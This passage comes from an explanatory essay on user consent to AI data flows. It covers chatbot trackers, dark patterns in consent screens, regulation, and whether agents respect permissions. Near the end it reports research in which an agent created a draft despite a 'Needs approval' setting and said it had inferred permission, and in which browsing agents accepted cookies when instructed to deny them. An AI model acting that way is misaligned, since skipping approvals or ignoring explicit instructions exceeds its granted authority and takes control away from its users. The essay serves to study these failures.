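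Much of this seems to be accidental. Trackers on news sites routinely read page titles. A chatbot gives each conversation its own page and a title that summarises the user's question, and a tracker there reads that title too. If the user pasted in her hospital letter, the title might be something like "Sick leave after surgery", and a company she had never heard of could receive it.

Bekos and colleagues accepted any cookie or consent prompts, as many people do, so some of these transfers may have had recorded consent. But a visitor who accepts cookies probably does not think she is sharing the subject of her next medical question.

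Both studies tested websites rather than assistants built into phones, and neither could establish what the recipients did with the data. Jazlan and colleagues also found that private chat modes exposed no conversation content or identity to outside companies. Users got more protection than the sites told them about, because the notices for these modes covered storage, training and personalisation but not tracking. However, only seven of the 20 chatbots offered a private mode, and none of the three that sent readable conversations to Clarity did.

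### When a prompt names a company

The prompt "Send to Google Cloud?" could describe very different transfers. Google might only provide the machines, with no way to read a user's letter. It might be able to read the letter but have promised not to keep it. Or it might read the letter, store it and use it to improve its products. Many people would agree to the first arrangement and refuse the last, but the prompt would name the same company in all three cases.

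In July, journalists who cover Apple for a living disagreed over whether PCC protected these requests, so ordinary users can hardly be expected to understand Apple's prompt correctly. Even Cult of Mac, which kept the prompt separate from PCC, compared the arrangement to iCloud running on Amazon's hardware and wrote that "Google owns the servers, but Apple still owns the rules". A reader could take this to mean that Google only stores data for Apple that it can't read, when it actually receives the request.

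A prompt can also make a transfer sound worse than it is. When someone turns on an app that filters text messages, iOS warns that the developer "will receive" the text, attachments and sender information of messages from unknown senders. In *Misleading iOS prompt claims developers "will receive" user data*, a post on Apple's developer site, the maker of one such app complained that the app collected no data and that the warning had alarmed its users. If that is true, some people may have refused a harmless service because Apple used the same warning for every developer.

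One more sentence could prevent both mistakes. For the hospital letter, it might be "Google can read this letter while it handles your request, but has agreed not to keep it." That is short enough for a prompt, and the user would learn from it that her privacy depends on a promise, though she would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### The relative in the letter

Suppose the hospital letter mentions that the user's sister had the same disease at 38. The user may understand everything about the transfer and be happy with it, but her sister doesn't know it is happening.

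Companies deal with this partly by relying on a legal basis other than consent. Google tells users in the EU and UK that it processes "personal data about others" on the basis of legitimate interests, for example when a user asks for a summary of an email from a named contact. It therefore does not need the contact's consent. Google also tells users to upload only content that they have the "rights and permissions" to use. This leaves the user responsible for protecting her sister's data, although few people would think to ask a relative's permission before having an assistant read a letter.

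Some information about other people reaches companies without anyone choosing a document to send. According to its notice for the older Siri, Apple receives data under a random identifier, including the names people have given to faces in Photos.

Asking everyone would be impractical. Most emails mention somebody else, and people have always discussed relatives with doctors, friends and colleagues. Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity can separate ordinary sharing from intrusive sharing. It treats a data flow as proper when it fits the norms of the setting the data came from. The sister might expect her diagnosis to reach a doctor assessing the family's risk, but probably not to reach an AI company because someone needed two weeks off work.

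The user can take this into account if she notices the line, because she may know how private her sister is. A prompt could help by pointing out that the letter contains another person's health information. Removing the sister's name might not be enough, since a letter about an inherited disease can reveal something about close relatives it never mentions. The sister may have a right under EU law to object to what a company does with her data, but she would first have to find out that the company had it.

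### Consent on trust

Few patients know how an anaesthetic works, but they trust the anaesthetist, and people still treat their consent to surgery as valid. By the same reasoning, a user doesn't need to understand servers or model weights to let an assistant read her letter. On Manson and O'Neill's account of consent, she needs to know which protection she is waiving and be able to find out more if she becomes suspicious.

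This is a good answer to anyone who demands technical knowledge, and it is hard to see how people could manage without trust. EFF's *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* describes AI data flows as "incredibly difficult to keep track of". It advises people to list all the software they use for sensitive work and check whether each program has added AI, but the results of a single check could soon be out of date. The guide's examples include the PDF reader Adobe Acrobat, whose new AI features may send private documents to the cloud without the user intending it.

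But the anaesthetist's patient has good reasons for trust. Other experts check the anaesthetist's training, and a serious mistake could end a career. Trust in an AI company is warranted to the extent that outsiders can check what it does with data and it has much to lose if it breaks its word. Research like Jazlan's provides some of that checking, and lawsuits may provide some of the penalty. Bekos and colleagues mention class-action complaints against OpenAI and Perplexity alleging that trackers on the companies' sites passed on information about conversations. However, research and lawsuits usually come after the data has been sent, and outside researchers can see what leaves a website more easily than what happens on a company's servers.

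Users' trust does not seem to follow the evidence closely. Participants in Kwesi and colleagues' survey felt about as protected by an extra login step as by a delete button, although a login does not limit what the company itself can do. But 59 of the 354 participants thought that no control could really protect them, including one who said of Facebook, "I can't make them delete their copy." If someone agrees because she thinks refusing is pointless, her consent does not show trust.

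Trust can also rest on a false belief about the law. Kwesi and colleagues cite research in which many chatbot users thought that laws such as HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protected their conversations. HIPAA does not cover most of these services. The user may trust the hospital with her letter because its staff have a legal duty to keep it confidential. If she sends the same letter to a chatbot because she thinks that duty still applies, her decision rests on a misunderstanding that a prompt could address in one line.

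## Free choice: how consent screens are designed to get a yes

A user may know exactly where her hospital letter would go and still agree to send it because the screen makes it hard to refuse. The company that writes the question usually wants the data, so it has a reason to make "yes" the easier answer. Most of the evidence comes from cookie banners, the website notices that ask visitors to accept cookies, which are small files that let companies recognise people and often track them. Setup screens for AI products use some of the same designs.

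### Dark patterns and other influences

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people to a choice they would not otherwise make. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) apply the term to interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users, or make it hard for them to express what they want.

Bad design can have the same effect unintentionally. If the refusal button falls off the bottom of a small phone's screen because nobody tested it there, the user is no freer than if someone had hidden it on purpose. Outsiders also rarely know what a designer intended. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) quotes a US Senate bill that would have avoided this problem by covering any interface with "the purpose or substantial effect" of impairing users' choices.

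A company persuades a user when it gives her a reason she can assess for herself. For example, it may tell her that its server model writes better drafts than the one on her phone. If that is true and she can refuse as easily as she can agree, the company has influenced her fairly.

A protective default, such as a training switch that starts "off", steers people, because many never change it. But with this default, inaction doesn't count as agreement. If she overlooks the switch, the company gains no right to use her letter.

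### Common devices

*Cookiescanner* (2023) summarises a classification by Gray and colleagues, who group dark patterns into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. On a screen that asks about the hospital letter, they might look like this:

- **A preselected option.** A switch marked "Help improve the assistant" is already on, so the user shares the letter for training if she taps "Continue".
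- **Unequal buttons.** "Allow" is large and blue, and "Don't allow" is small grey text.
- **A hidden refusal.** The screen offers "Allow" and "Settings", and she can refuse only on the next screen.
- **Repeated asking.** She refuses on Monday and gets the same question on Tuesday. A yes would have ended the questions.
- **"Not now" in place of "no".** She can postpone the decision but has no way to record that she has made it.
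- **Loss of the service.** If she refuses to let the company train on her letter, the assistant stops drafting messages.

If a model can't write a draft without the user's letter, it is fair that a user who refuses to send the letter gets no draft. But the model can write the draft without being trained on the letter, so a company that withholds the draft unless the user also agrees to training is using it to get training data.

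### What people do with a preselected answer

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested banner designs on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website without telling them beforehand. One banner listed purposes such as analytics and marketing, with a checkbox beside each and a submit button. Among visitors who made a choice, 83.55% accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16% when they were empty.

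These percentages leave out the many visitors who ignored the banner. Among all visitors, about 30% of phone users and 10% of computer users accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty.

Most people probably just pressed the button that would remove the banner. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on a banner said they clicked because it annoyed them. The website recorded a click as a yes if the boxes were already ticked and as a no if they were empty, so neither result is a good estimate of how many people wanted to be tracked. When the banner instead offered equal "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more visitors accepted than declined.

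The website may have been unusual, so Utz and colleagues compared their results with about 3 million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other sites. In those records, 98.84% of people accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, and 5.59% did when they were not.

The survey also shows that people can expect a penalty for refusing even when there is none. When Utz and colleagues asked what would happen if someone clicked "Decline", 28 of 94 people expected to lose access to the website. A company can benefit from this belief without threatening to block anyone, because people have already learned from other websites to expect it.

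### Hidden refusals and coloured buttons

Nouwens and colleagues used a browser plug-in to show eight banner designs to 40 people. Removing the refusal button from the first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Whether the banner blocked the page or sat at its edge made no difference.

The size of that effect was uncertain because there were so few participants. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment with 3,947 people in France, run by a partnership that included the CNIL, the French data protection authority. Participants had to find product details on three fictional shopping websites, which the researchers presented as real. On the first two, each person saw one of six banners. On the third, everyone saw the neutral banner.

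| Banner on the first two websites | Refused or customised, first website | Refused or customised, third website | Satisfied with their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with equal buttons | 17% | 19% | 54% |
| Refusal hidden on a second screen | 4% | 10% | 44% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | Little change | 55% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% | 58% |
| Buttons that mention tracking | 47% | 36% | 64% |
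| Traffic-light colours and symbols | 38% | 27% | 64% |

Hiding the option to refuse had a large effect, and some of it carried over to the third website, even though people could refuse there with one click. An unfair banner may therefore affect how people answer the next company's fair one. But people saw the third website minutes after the first, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

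Highlighting "Accept" made almost no difference. Bielova and colleagues suggest that this is because people already accept out of habit, which is the reason half of those who accepted gave. Highlighting "Decline", which works against that habit, doubled the refusal rate.

In the newest of these experiments, *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), 563 people in the US installed a browser extension and used it on real websites. The extension replaced the websites' banners with one of six designs and tried to pass each answer on to the site. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week.

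With a neutral banner, participants rejected all cookies on 24% of the assigned sites and 14% of the sites they visited on their own. Hiding the "reject" button lowered the first rate by 17.8 percentage points (about three quarters) and the second by 9.4 (about two thirds). Changes in colour or order moved acceptance by less than 4 points. In both studies, hiding the option to refuse had far more effect than highlighting "Accept", though Utz and colleagues found that highlighting had a larger effect when it turned a plain "Accept" link into a coloured button.

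Farronato and colleagues also found that, in ordinary browsing, people used the small X to close 22% of neutral banners. Of the participants, 52.2% thought that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies. Most US websites treat it as acceptance, so they record consent from people who meant to refuse.

People's sense of control is a poor guide to whether a consent screen is fair. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with online participants. The first tested designs that steered people towards agreeing, and the second reversed those designs to steer people towards refusing. About 94% agreed in the first experiment and 53% in the second. In both, people felt more in control when the design made one of the options harder to reach.

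### Can people protect themselves?

Visitors to a shopping website may not care much about cookies, so a slight push could change their answer. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested a decision with more at stake by offering people an identity-theft protection service that they believed would cost them money. Mild dark patterns more than doubled the share who signed up, and aggressive ones almost quadrupled it. Only the aggressive designs made people angry. A company that wants to keep its customers may therefore do best with a mild design, which users are also less likely to complain about.

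Strahilevitz and other researchers later tested whether people can resist these designs when they try. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes how more than 1,700 people made six privacy choices while signing up for what looked like a new video streaming service. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private option every time. Some participants then saw dark patterns such as preselected options, extra clicks and repeated requests to reconsider.

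According to University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive*, the instruction helped, but the dark patterns still led many of these people to share data. They had a clear goal and knew the exercise was about privacy. Someone hurrying to message her employer has neither advantage, so advice to read consent screens carefully is unlikely to protect her on its own.

### Consent screens in AI products

An AI company may ask a user for permission to send her letter to a remote model so it can draft a message she requested. It may also ask to keep the letter and train future models on it, which mainly benefits the company. This second request is more like an advertiser's request to set a cookie, and the company has more reason to steer her toward agreeing to it.

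Since 14 September 2026, Apple has shown people who turn on Siri AI a screen that asks them to help "improve Siri and Apple Intelligence". The options are "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a 9to5Mac report that Apple collects the same type of data as before from people who agree, but now also uses it to train the models behind its AI features.

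Apple's consent screen passes the most important tests. Apple takes nothing unless the user agrees, and she can decline with one tap on the same screen. Unlike "Continue", the label "Share Audio and Text" also describes what she would be doing.

The "Not Now" label is the weak point. If Apple never asks again, it is just an awkward way to say "no". If the screen comes back after each update, people who have already decided to refuse will have to keep refusing, while those who agree won't be asked again. Neither label mentions that Apple will train models on the data or that reviewers may see it.

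Turning off AI features may have become harder. Tsai quotes a user who says that iOS 26 had one switch for all of Apple Intelligence, but that in iOS 27 people have to turn off each feature separately.

Several of the main chatbots don't ask people whether their chats can be used for training. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compared the published settings of five services on 6 September. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity train on people's chats unless they opt out, though Gemini's default applies only to adults. Grok has a training switch, but its maker doesn't publish whether it starts on or off. Paying for a personal subscription doesn't change any of these defaults.

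A setting that is on by default doesn't count as opt-in consent, however easy it is to turn off. It may still be legal in the EU on a basis other than consent, but then the company can't claim that its users agreed. Vonk works with these tools every day and had not known the switches existed.

Opting out of training may not cover every chat either. Vonk reports that rating a ChatGPT answer with a thumbs up or down releases the whole chat for training, even if the user has turned training off. She might give a clumsy draft a thumbs down and release the letter along with it.

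Gemini may also tie training to a useful feature. Vonk left its activity setting on because the connection to Gmail and Drive would not work otherwise. If that is right, a user who wants help with her mail must also accept training. However, according to Google's notice, the company receives data from connected apps whether the setting is on or off, which suggests that at least some connections work with it off.

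In August 2025, Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train models on chats from personal accounts with Claude, its chatbot. Existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button for the new terms. The switch for allowing training was below the button in smaller type, and it was already on. Anyone who accepted the terms without noticing the switch let Anthropic train on their chats and keep them for up to five years instead of 30 days.

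This screen preselected the answer and attached it to a button for something else, so it fails on two counts. It passes on two others because the switch was on the first screen and people who turned it off could keep using Claude. They could also choose "Not now", but only until a deadline that autumn.

Anthropic's pricing page now lists the training setting as "none by default", according to Vonk, and new users choose a setting when they create an account. Vonk could not determine whether the sign-up switch starts on or off. If it starts on, the "none by default" claim would be hard to defend.

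In June 2025, Meta began asking some Facebook users to allow "cloud processing" of the photos on their phones, including ones they had never posted. In return, Facebook would suggest collages, event summaries and AI-edited versions of the photos. The feature stayed off unless the user allowed it, and the request had a button for refusing, so on these two points it was better than most cookie banners.

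The request appeared while people were creating a Story, a post that disappears after a day, so they were probably thinking about one or two pictures. But agreeing let Facebook keep selecting and uploading photos. A photo of the hospital letter could be among them, months after the user had forgotten the request. Meta said it would not use the photos to target advertising, and later that it would not train its AI on them unless people edited them with its AI tools or shared them. Those limits apply only after the letter has left the phone. With a photo picker, she would have sent only the pictures she chose.

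### What regulators require

Under EU law, the validity of consent depends partly on the design of the screen. Nouwens and colleagues explain that pre-ticked boxes are banned and that regulators expect refusing to be as easy as agreeing. The UK's data protection authority says that a design which emphasises "agree" over "reject" does not comply.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has published guidance on deceptive design in social media. Bielova and colleagues use its categories to describe cookie banners. "Longer than necessary" means people need more steps to protect their privacy than to give it up. "Look over here" means something more eye-catching distracts them from the option they need.

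The guidance is not binding, and the EDPB has set a low standard for button colours. Its task force on cookie banners said a refusal button could be manifestly misleading if its text were "unreadable to virtually any user", so a pale button that people can barely read is harder to challenge. Given the experiments, regulators are probably right to tackle hidden buttons first.

French authorities have been stricter, and their binding decisions in individual cases require websites to offer a refusal on the first screen. France fined Google €150 million for putting the refusal one click further away, as *Cookiescanner* notes, and Google added a "Reject all" button in Europe in 2022. The EU's Digital Services Act also restricts dark patterns on online platforms, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the GDPR. However, the Act's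 ban excludes practices that the GDPR already covers, so it adds little for most consent screens.

Under California's privacy law, an agreement that a company obtains through dark patterns does not count as consent, according to National Law Review. The state fined the health publisher Healthline $1.55 million, partly for deceptive consent banners, according to AdExchanger's *Goodbye Legalese, Hello Easy Privacy Fixes*. The sums are much larger when dark patterns cost people money. Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission over how it signed people up for Prime and made it hard to cancel.

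For years, these rules had little visible effect on most websites. In September 2019, sixteen months after the GDPR took effect, Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular UK websites that used one of five common banner suppliers. Only 11.8% met three requirements: people had to take an action to consent, could refuse as easily as accept, and faced no pre-ticked boxes. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence* cites another study that found dark patterns on 297 of 300 news websites.

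Banner suppliers are part of the reason. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on privacy rules, cites a finding that 38% of suppliers offered no design without a nudge. A website owner who bought a banner to comply with the law might therefore have had no fair version to choose. Regulators could use this, since correcting a few suppliers' templates would change thousands of websites. The same is true of phones, where Apple and Google design the permission boxes that every app uses.

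There is some evidence of progress in California. Strahilevitz, who helped draft the state's rules, is studying their effects with other researchers. They have found that the rules work but that companies exploit the gaps. *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024) also found prohibited designs, and others that used loopholes, on websites subject to California's law.

### Is it steering to make "yes" harder?

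Apple chose wording for App Tracking Transparency that discourages people from sharing data. Critics object that if companies shouldn't push people to agree, perhaps regulators shouldn't push them to refuse either.

Farronato and colleagues found some support for the criticism. When one of their designs hid the "accept" button but not the "reject" button, acceptance fell by 46 percentage points on the assigned websites, from 65%, and by 43 points in ordinary browsing, from 61%. But rejections in ordinary browsing rose by only 9 points, while the share of people who closed the banner without answering rose by 30. Many of them had probably wanted to accept but did not think it was worth the extra click.

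Farronato and colleagues also estimated how much each policy would benefit users. They found that if each website has to ask for consent separately, users do best when the banner shows all the options and treats closing it as acceptance, because most users accept when nobody steers them.

That conclusion may not apply to more sensitive data. Participants accepted cookies less often on political, government and adult sites than on shopping sites. They had also agreed to install software that recorded their browsing, so they may have been more relaxed about tracking than other people. The estimate also leaves out the effect of one person's choice on others, such as the sister in the hospital letter.

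In Bielova and colleagues' survey, by contrast, 31% of participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data online in any way, but only 17% refused or customised cookies on the neutral banner. So at least 14% accepted tracking despite saying they were uncomfortable sharing data. When the option to refuse was hidden, at least 27% did.

The banner with the buttons "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked" raised refusals to 47%, close to the 48% who did not say they were comfortable sharing data without knowing its use. But similar totals don't show that the same people are in both groups, and someone who tells a survey that she dislikes sharing data may still accept it to read a page. The label was also one-sided, since it mentioned the drawback of accepting and none of the benefits. People who saw it were more satisfied with their choice, but less likely to think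 that the designer had their interests in mind.

Separating defaults from friction resolves part of the disagreement. A default determines what happens when the user gives no answer, and every system needs one. For the hospital letter it should be "no", because she can correct a mistaken refusal with a tap but can't take back a letter that a company has read. Friction affects people who do answer, and the case for using it to favour either answer is much weaker. The phone can keep the letter until she decides, and offer "Send" and "Don't send" as equal buttons on the same screen.

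An extra step before she can agree may still be worthwhile if it shows her something she needs to know, for example that the letter mentions her sister's illness. But if the phone adds that step to every request, she will soon learn to tap through it.

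## Scope and enforcement: whether the answer governs what the agent does

A screen with equal "Send" and "Don't send" buttons lets the user answer freely, but to give her control, her answer must also cover the transfer that follows, and the system must enforce that answer and let her withdraw it. AI agents make both conditions harder to meet because an agent works out most of its steps after the user has answered.

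### Steps that nobody knew about when the user agreed

Suppose the user asks her assistant to tell her employer about her time off, and lets it use her data to do so. The assistant finds the hospital letter, which is a scanned image, so it calls another company's service to turn the image into text. The letter mentions a follow-up appointment, so the assistant checks her calendar. It also opens her employer's sick-leave policy to see who should get the message. Each step is reasonable, but she didn't know about any of them when she gave her consent.

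Programmers fix the sequence of steps in conventional software in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. In their example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records and sends it to one recipient. It reads the records, may pass them to a hosted service for processing, gives the draft to a second agent for review, and delivers the report. Each step needs its own permission, because permission to read a document does not include permission to send it elsewhere.

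The agent also chooses how to do the task. In Zhou and Zhang's example, it could process the approved records locally, or retrieve a larger set of data and send that to a hosted service. If it picks the hosted service, it needs permission to send the data, but only because of the plan it chose. A user who sees the prompt "Send your letter to a remote model to write this message?" might reasonably think there is no other way to write the message.

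Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for a plan that would do the job well enough with the permissions the user has already granted. Such a plan satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires and G is the set the user has granted. The agent should ask for more only if it finds no such plan. For the hospital letter, this means trying the phone's own model before asking to use a remote one. Apple, by contrast, has Siri AI choose a model based on quality and speed.

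### Counting the possible flows

EU regulators take "specific" consent to mean a separate opt-in for each purpose. To see what this would involve for an agent, count the flows that could occur in the hospital-letter task:

- Six sources: the dates in the letter, the rest of the letter, the other messages in the email thread, the calendar, the address book and the sick-leave policy.
- Three recipients: the company that runs the remote model, the service that reads scanned images, and the employer.
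- Three purposes: finishing this task, keeping the data for later tasks, and the recipient's own use, such as training a model.

That makes 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 possible flows. The user probably wants eight of them, all for finishing this task. Five go to the remote model, which needs everything except the other messages in the thread. Two go to the image service, which needs both parts of the letter, and one goes to the employer, who needs the dates.

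One broad question, such as "Allow the assistant to use your data?", covers all 54 flows. If she says yes, she permits 46 she doesn't want, and if she says no, she loses the eight she does. Separate prompts would let her choose exactly, but at five seconds each they would take four and a half minutes, probably longer than writing to her employer herself. Each additional service the agent can call adds 18 flows.

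Many of the 54 flows would never happen. For example, the agent has no reason to send an address book to a service that reads images. A system that asked only about the flows that came up would need far fewer prompts. But the broad grant does not rule out the other flows, and the user cannot tell in advance which ones will come up.

A few well-chosen limits would work much better than either approach. Letting recipients use the data only for this task leaves 18 flows. Sending the employer only the dates reduces them to 13, and sending the image service only the letter reduces them to nine. Keeping the rest of the email thread away from the remote model leaves the eight she wants. But she could not have set these limits at the start, because she did not yet know that the letter was a scan or that the thread described her sister's illness.

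### Contextual integrity

People follow limits like these every day without writing them down. Someone who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to discuss it with a specialist but not with her employer. Contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's account of proper data flows, builds on such expectations. *Capable but Careless* (2026) points out that, on this view, sending sensitive text is a violation only when it breaks the norms of the original setting. Sending a highly sensitive diagnosis to a surgeon is therefore proper, while giving out a home address can be a violation even if all the neighbours know it.

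The theory describes a flow with five parameters. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with an insurance agent who asks an AI agent to send a client's insurance details to a coworker on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The table adds two flows from the hospital-letter task.

| Parameter | Insurance example | Dates to the employer | Sister's illness to the AI company |
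|---|---|---|---|
| Data type | Insurance information | Dates of absence | A relative's diagnosis |
| Subject | The client | The user | Her sister |
| Sender | The insurance agent | The user, through her assistant | The user, through her assistant |
| Recipient | A coworker | Her employer | The company that runs the remote model |
| Transmission principle (the terms of the flow) | A direct message in reply | An employee's notice of sick leave | Along with the rest of the thread, without the sister's knowledge |

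Changing one parameter can make a proper flow improper. In the second example, if the data type changes from dates to a diagnosis, the employer learns more than a notice of sick leave requires.

A grant of consent could use the same five parameters. For example, "Tell my employer the dates of my medical absences" would let the agent share those dates on many occasions, but not share the diagnosis or send the dates to anyone else. This is broader than approving each transfer separately and much narrower than permission to "use Mail".

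Researchers led by Google, including Nissenbaum, applied this approach to agents in the 2026 technical report *Open and emergent problems in agentic privacy and security: A contextual angle*. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, cite it to support the view that the right permissions depend on the user as well as the context. They imagine an agent whose maker lets it send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule hinders someone who books through a specialist travel service, and it allows too much for someone who never wants the agent to share a passport.

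One way to apply the theory is to write a new set of rules for each task. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue that hand-written policies and user confirmation, though imperfect, were enough for earlier systems such as phone apps, but that a general assistant works in too many contexts for them. Their system generates these rules in a form a person can check. According to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud now uses the design in its platform for business agents to compare each proposed action with the user's intent and with plain-language rules.

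The theory works best where norms are settled, but agents often act where they are not. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may work in many contexts at once and turn one instruction into actions across several services, which can make the relevant norms hard to identify in advance. The hospital letter starts in a medical setting, passes through an AI company and ends in a workplace. Medicine and employment have old norms about sick notes, but people have had little time to form expectations about whether an AI company should read one.

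Norms also cannot establish what a particular user wants. Contextual integrity can supply sensible default limits, but the user still needs a way to make exceptions.

Checking whether the agent completed its task will not reveal most leaks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) tested agents on multi-step tasks and found that most leaks occurred on steps where the agent completed its task but shared more than the recipients were authorised to know. A typical case is a message that gives the employer the right dates but also includes the diagnosis. The user might catch this by reading the draft, but she would not see what the assistant sent to the image service.

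### How a narrow answer becomes a broad permission

A system can fail to enforce the user's limits even when the user sets them correctly and each component follows its own rules. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly, but when it creates the credential that the mail service will check, it reduces the permission to "send mail". The mail service would therefore accept the credential as valid and deliver the summary even if the agent addressed it to Bob.

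Common technical standards make this kind of loss likely. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account with another company. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) criticizes OAuth for granting permission for a type of operation, such as transferring money, when the user's task implies one specific operation, such as transferring $100 to Bob. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes current agent systems as "all-or-nothing" because an agent gets either everything a service or web page offers or no access at all.

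A working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, shows how a delay between assigning a task and being asked for consent adds to the problem. In *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a woman asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday afternoon, the assistant has found a park and asks for permission to book it and change her calendar. The consent screen lists two technical permissions and does not mention the picnic. She might want to know which park it chose or what the booking costs, but she can only grant or deny the request. OAuth has no standard way to attach the reason for a request, and Chen and colleagues warn that she might not be able to tell this one from a phishing attack.

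More precise permissions alone would not fix this. Chen and colleagues describe a home with hundreds of connected devices, where a consent screen listing every capability separately could contain thousands of items.

They also point out that the permission system may not apply to a company's own AI. A service can ask for consent before an outside agent reads a user's documents because that agent has to request access. AI features built into the service usually make no such request, so there is no step at which to ask for consent. A user who refuses every outside agent may therefore have done nothing to limit the built-in AI.

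Limits can also fail when the agent divides up the work. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The agent passes the job to two other agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. Similarly, if the user allows the assistant to send her letter to one outside company, two helper agents could each send it to a different company.

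A grant can become broader without anyone changing it. A tool that used to run on its maker's own servers might start forwarding data to another company under the user's old permission, though its name and settings may look the same. Zhou and Zhang argue that the system should then check again whether the grant allows the new transfer.

### What agents do with the user's settings

Most agent products ask for permission in some way. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 of them as of April 2026. They looked for rules set in advance, approval during a task, and limits on what the agent can reach, and found each in at least 14 products.

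In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested what such settings do in practice in five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave each agent a few permissions, if it had any, asked it to do tasks such as writing an email, and repeated the tasks under every setting. Then they withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agent had lost access.

| Agent | How the user sets permissions | What the researchers found |
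|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each action | Under "Needs approval", software sometimes approved an action without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork (works with files on a computer) | Prompts for access to folders | The user could not withdraw access within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action that needs permission | The user could not approve anything in advance |
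| ChatGPT, agent mode (controls a remote browser) | No permissions for the browser | The agent opened Gmail, which needed permission outside this mode |
| Codex (programming agent) | Prompts, with optional automatic review | Automatic review was off by default, but once on it covered every tool in the session |

The Claude result is the most directly relevant to consent. The researchers set creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and then asked Claude for an email. Claude created the draft without an approval prompt, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the step as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They got the same result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

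The harm in this case was small, since someone who asks for an email presumably wants a draft, and a draft stays in her own account. But "Needs approval" leads a user to expect to be asked first, and she had no way to require that, because the other two settings were to allow the action every time or to block it.

With Claude Cowork, the problem was withdrawing permission. New sessions started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and still had theirs when reopened. A prompt about deleting files wrongly suggested that starting a new task would end the permission. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to withdraw permission permanently were to use the computer's own controls, if it had any, or to uninstall the app.

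Michael and Roesner conclude that frequent prompts can make users think they have more control than they do. They could not see inside the products, and because the products change quickly, the companies may have fixed some of these faults since. The findings still show that a researcher has to test a permission setting to know what it does.

The research systems had different weaknesses. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 and identified three common aims. Twelve proposals tried to save users effort, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language. Eleven defined permissions with mathematical precision. Twelve enforced permissions deterministically, so the same rule always gives the same result without relying on an AI model's judgement. None fully achieved all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those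 allowed it only between sessions. The commercial agents did better on this point.

Only one of the 21 systems, GAAP, treats the agent's provider as a party whose access users might want to limit. The others aim mainly to stop the agent from misusing its tools or leaking data to outsiders. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it doesn't address the main concern of someone deciding whether to send a medical letter to a remote model. If the model runs on the provider's server, the letter reaches that server when the model reads it, before the agent uses any tool to send it. Blocking the agent from sending mail therefore doesn't stop the mail it reads from leaving the user's phone.

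Zhang and Wang studied 18 web agents in *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026) and found similar faults. As Michael and Roesner summarise it, many agents offered only coarse permissions, and in some the options for withdrawing them were missing or deceptive. Zhang and Wang also found a mismatch between the "interaction-level" permissions users select and the broader "system-level" permissions that take effect. For example, a user might tap "Allow" to let an agent read one email, while the underlying connection gives it access to the whole mailbox.

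### When the agent gives consent itself

An agent that browses the web also encounters other companies' requests for consent, such as cookie banners. The user isn't there to answer them, but the task can't continue until someone does.

In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) ran 24,120 trials in which agents carried out tasks such as checking the weather on mock websites. A cookie banner in one of nine designs blocked each page. Agents with no privacy instructions accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they interacted with the banner. When the researchers instead told agents, "You MUST deny all cookies for user privacy," the agents still accepted cookies in 14.4% of trials.

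| Banner design | Accepted with no privacy instruction | Accepted when told to deny all cookies |
|---|---|---|
| No option to decline | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Boxes already ticked | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative wording | 98.6% | 12.1% |
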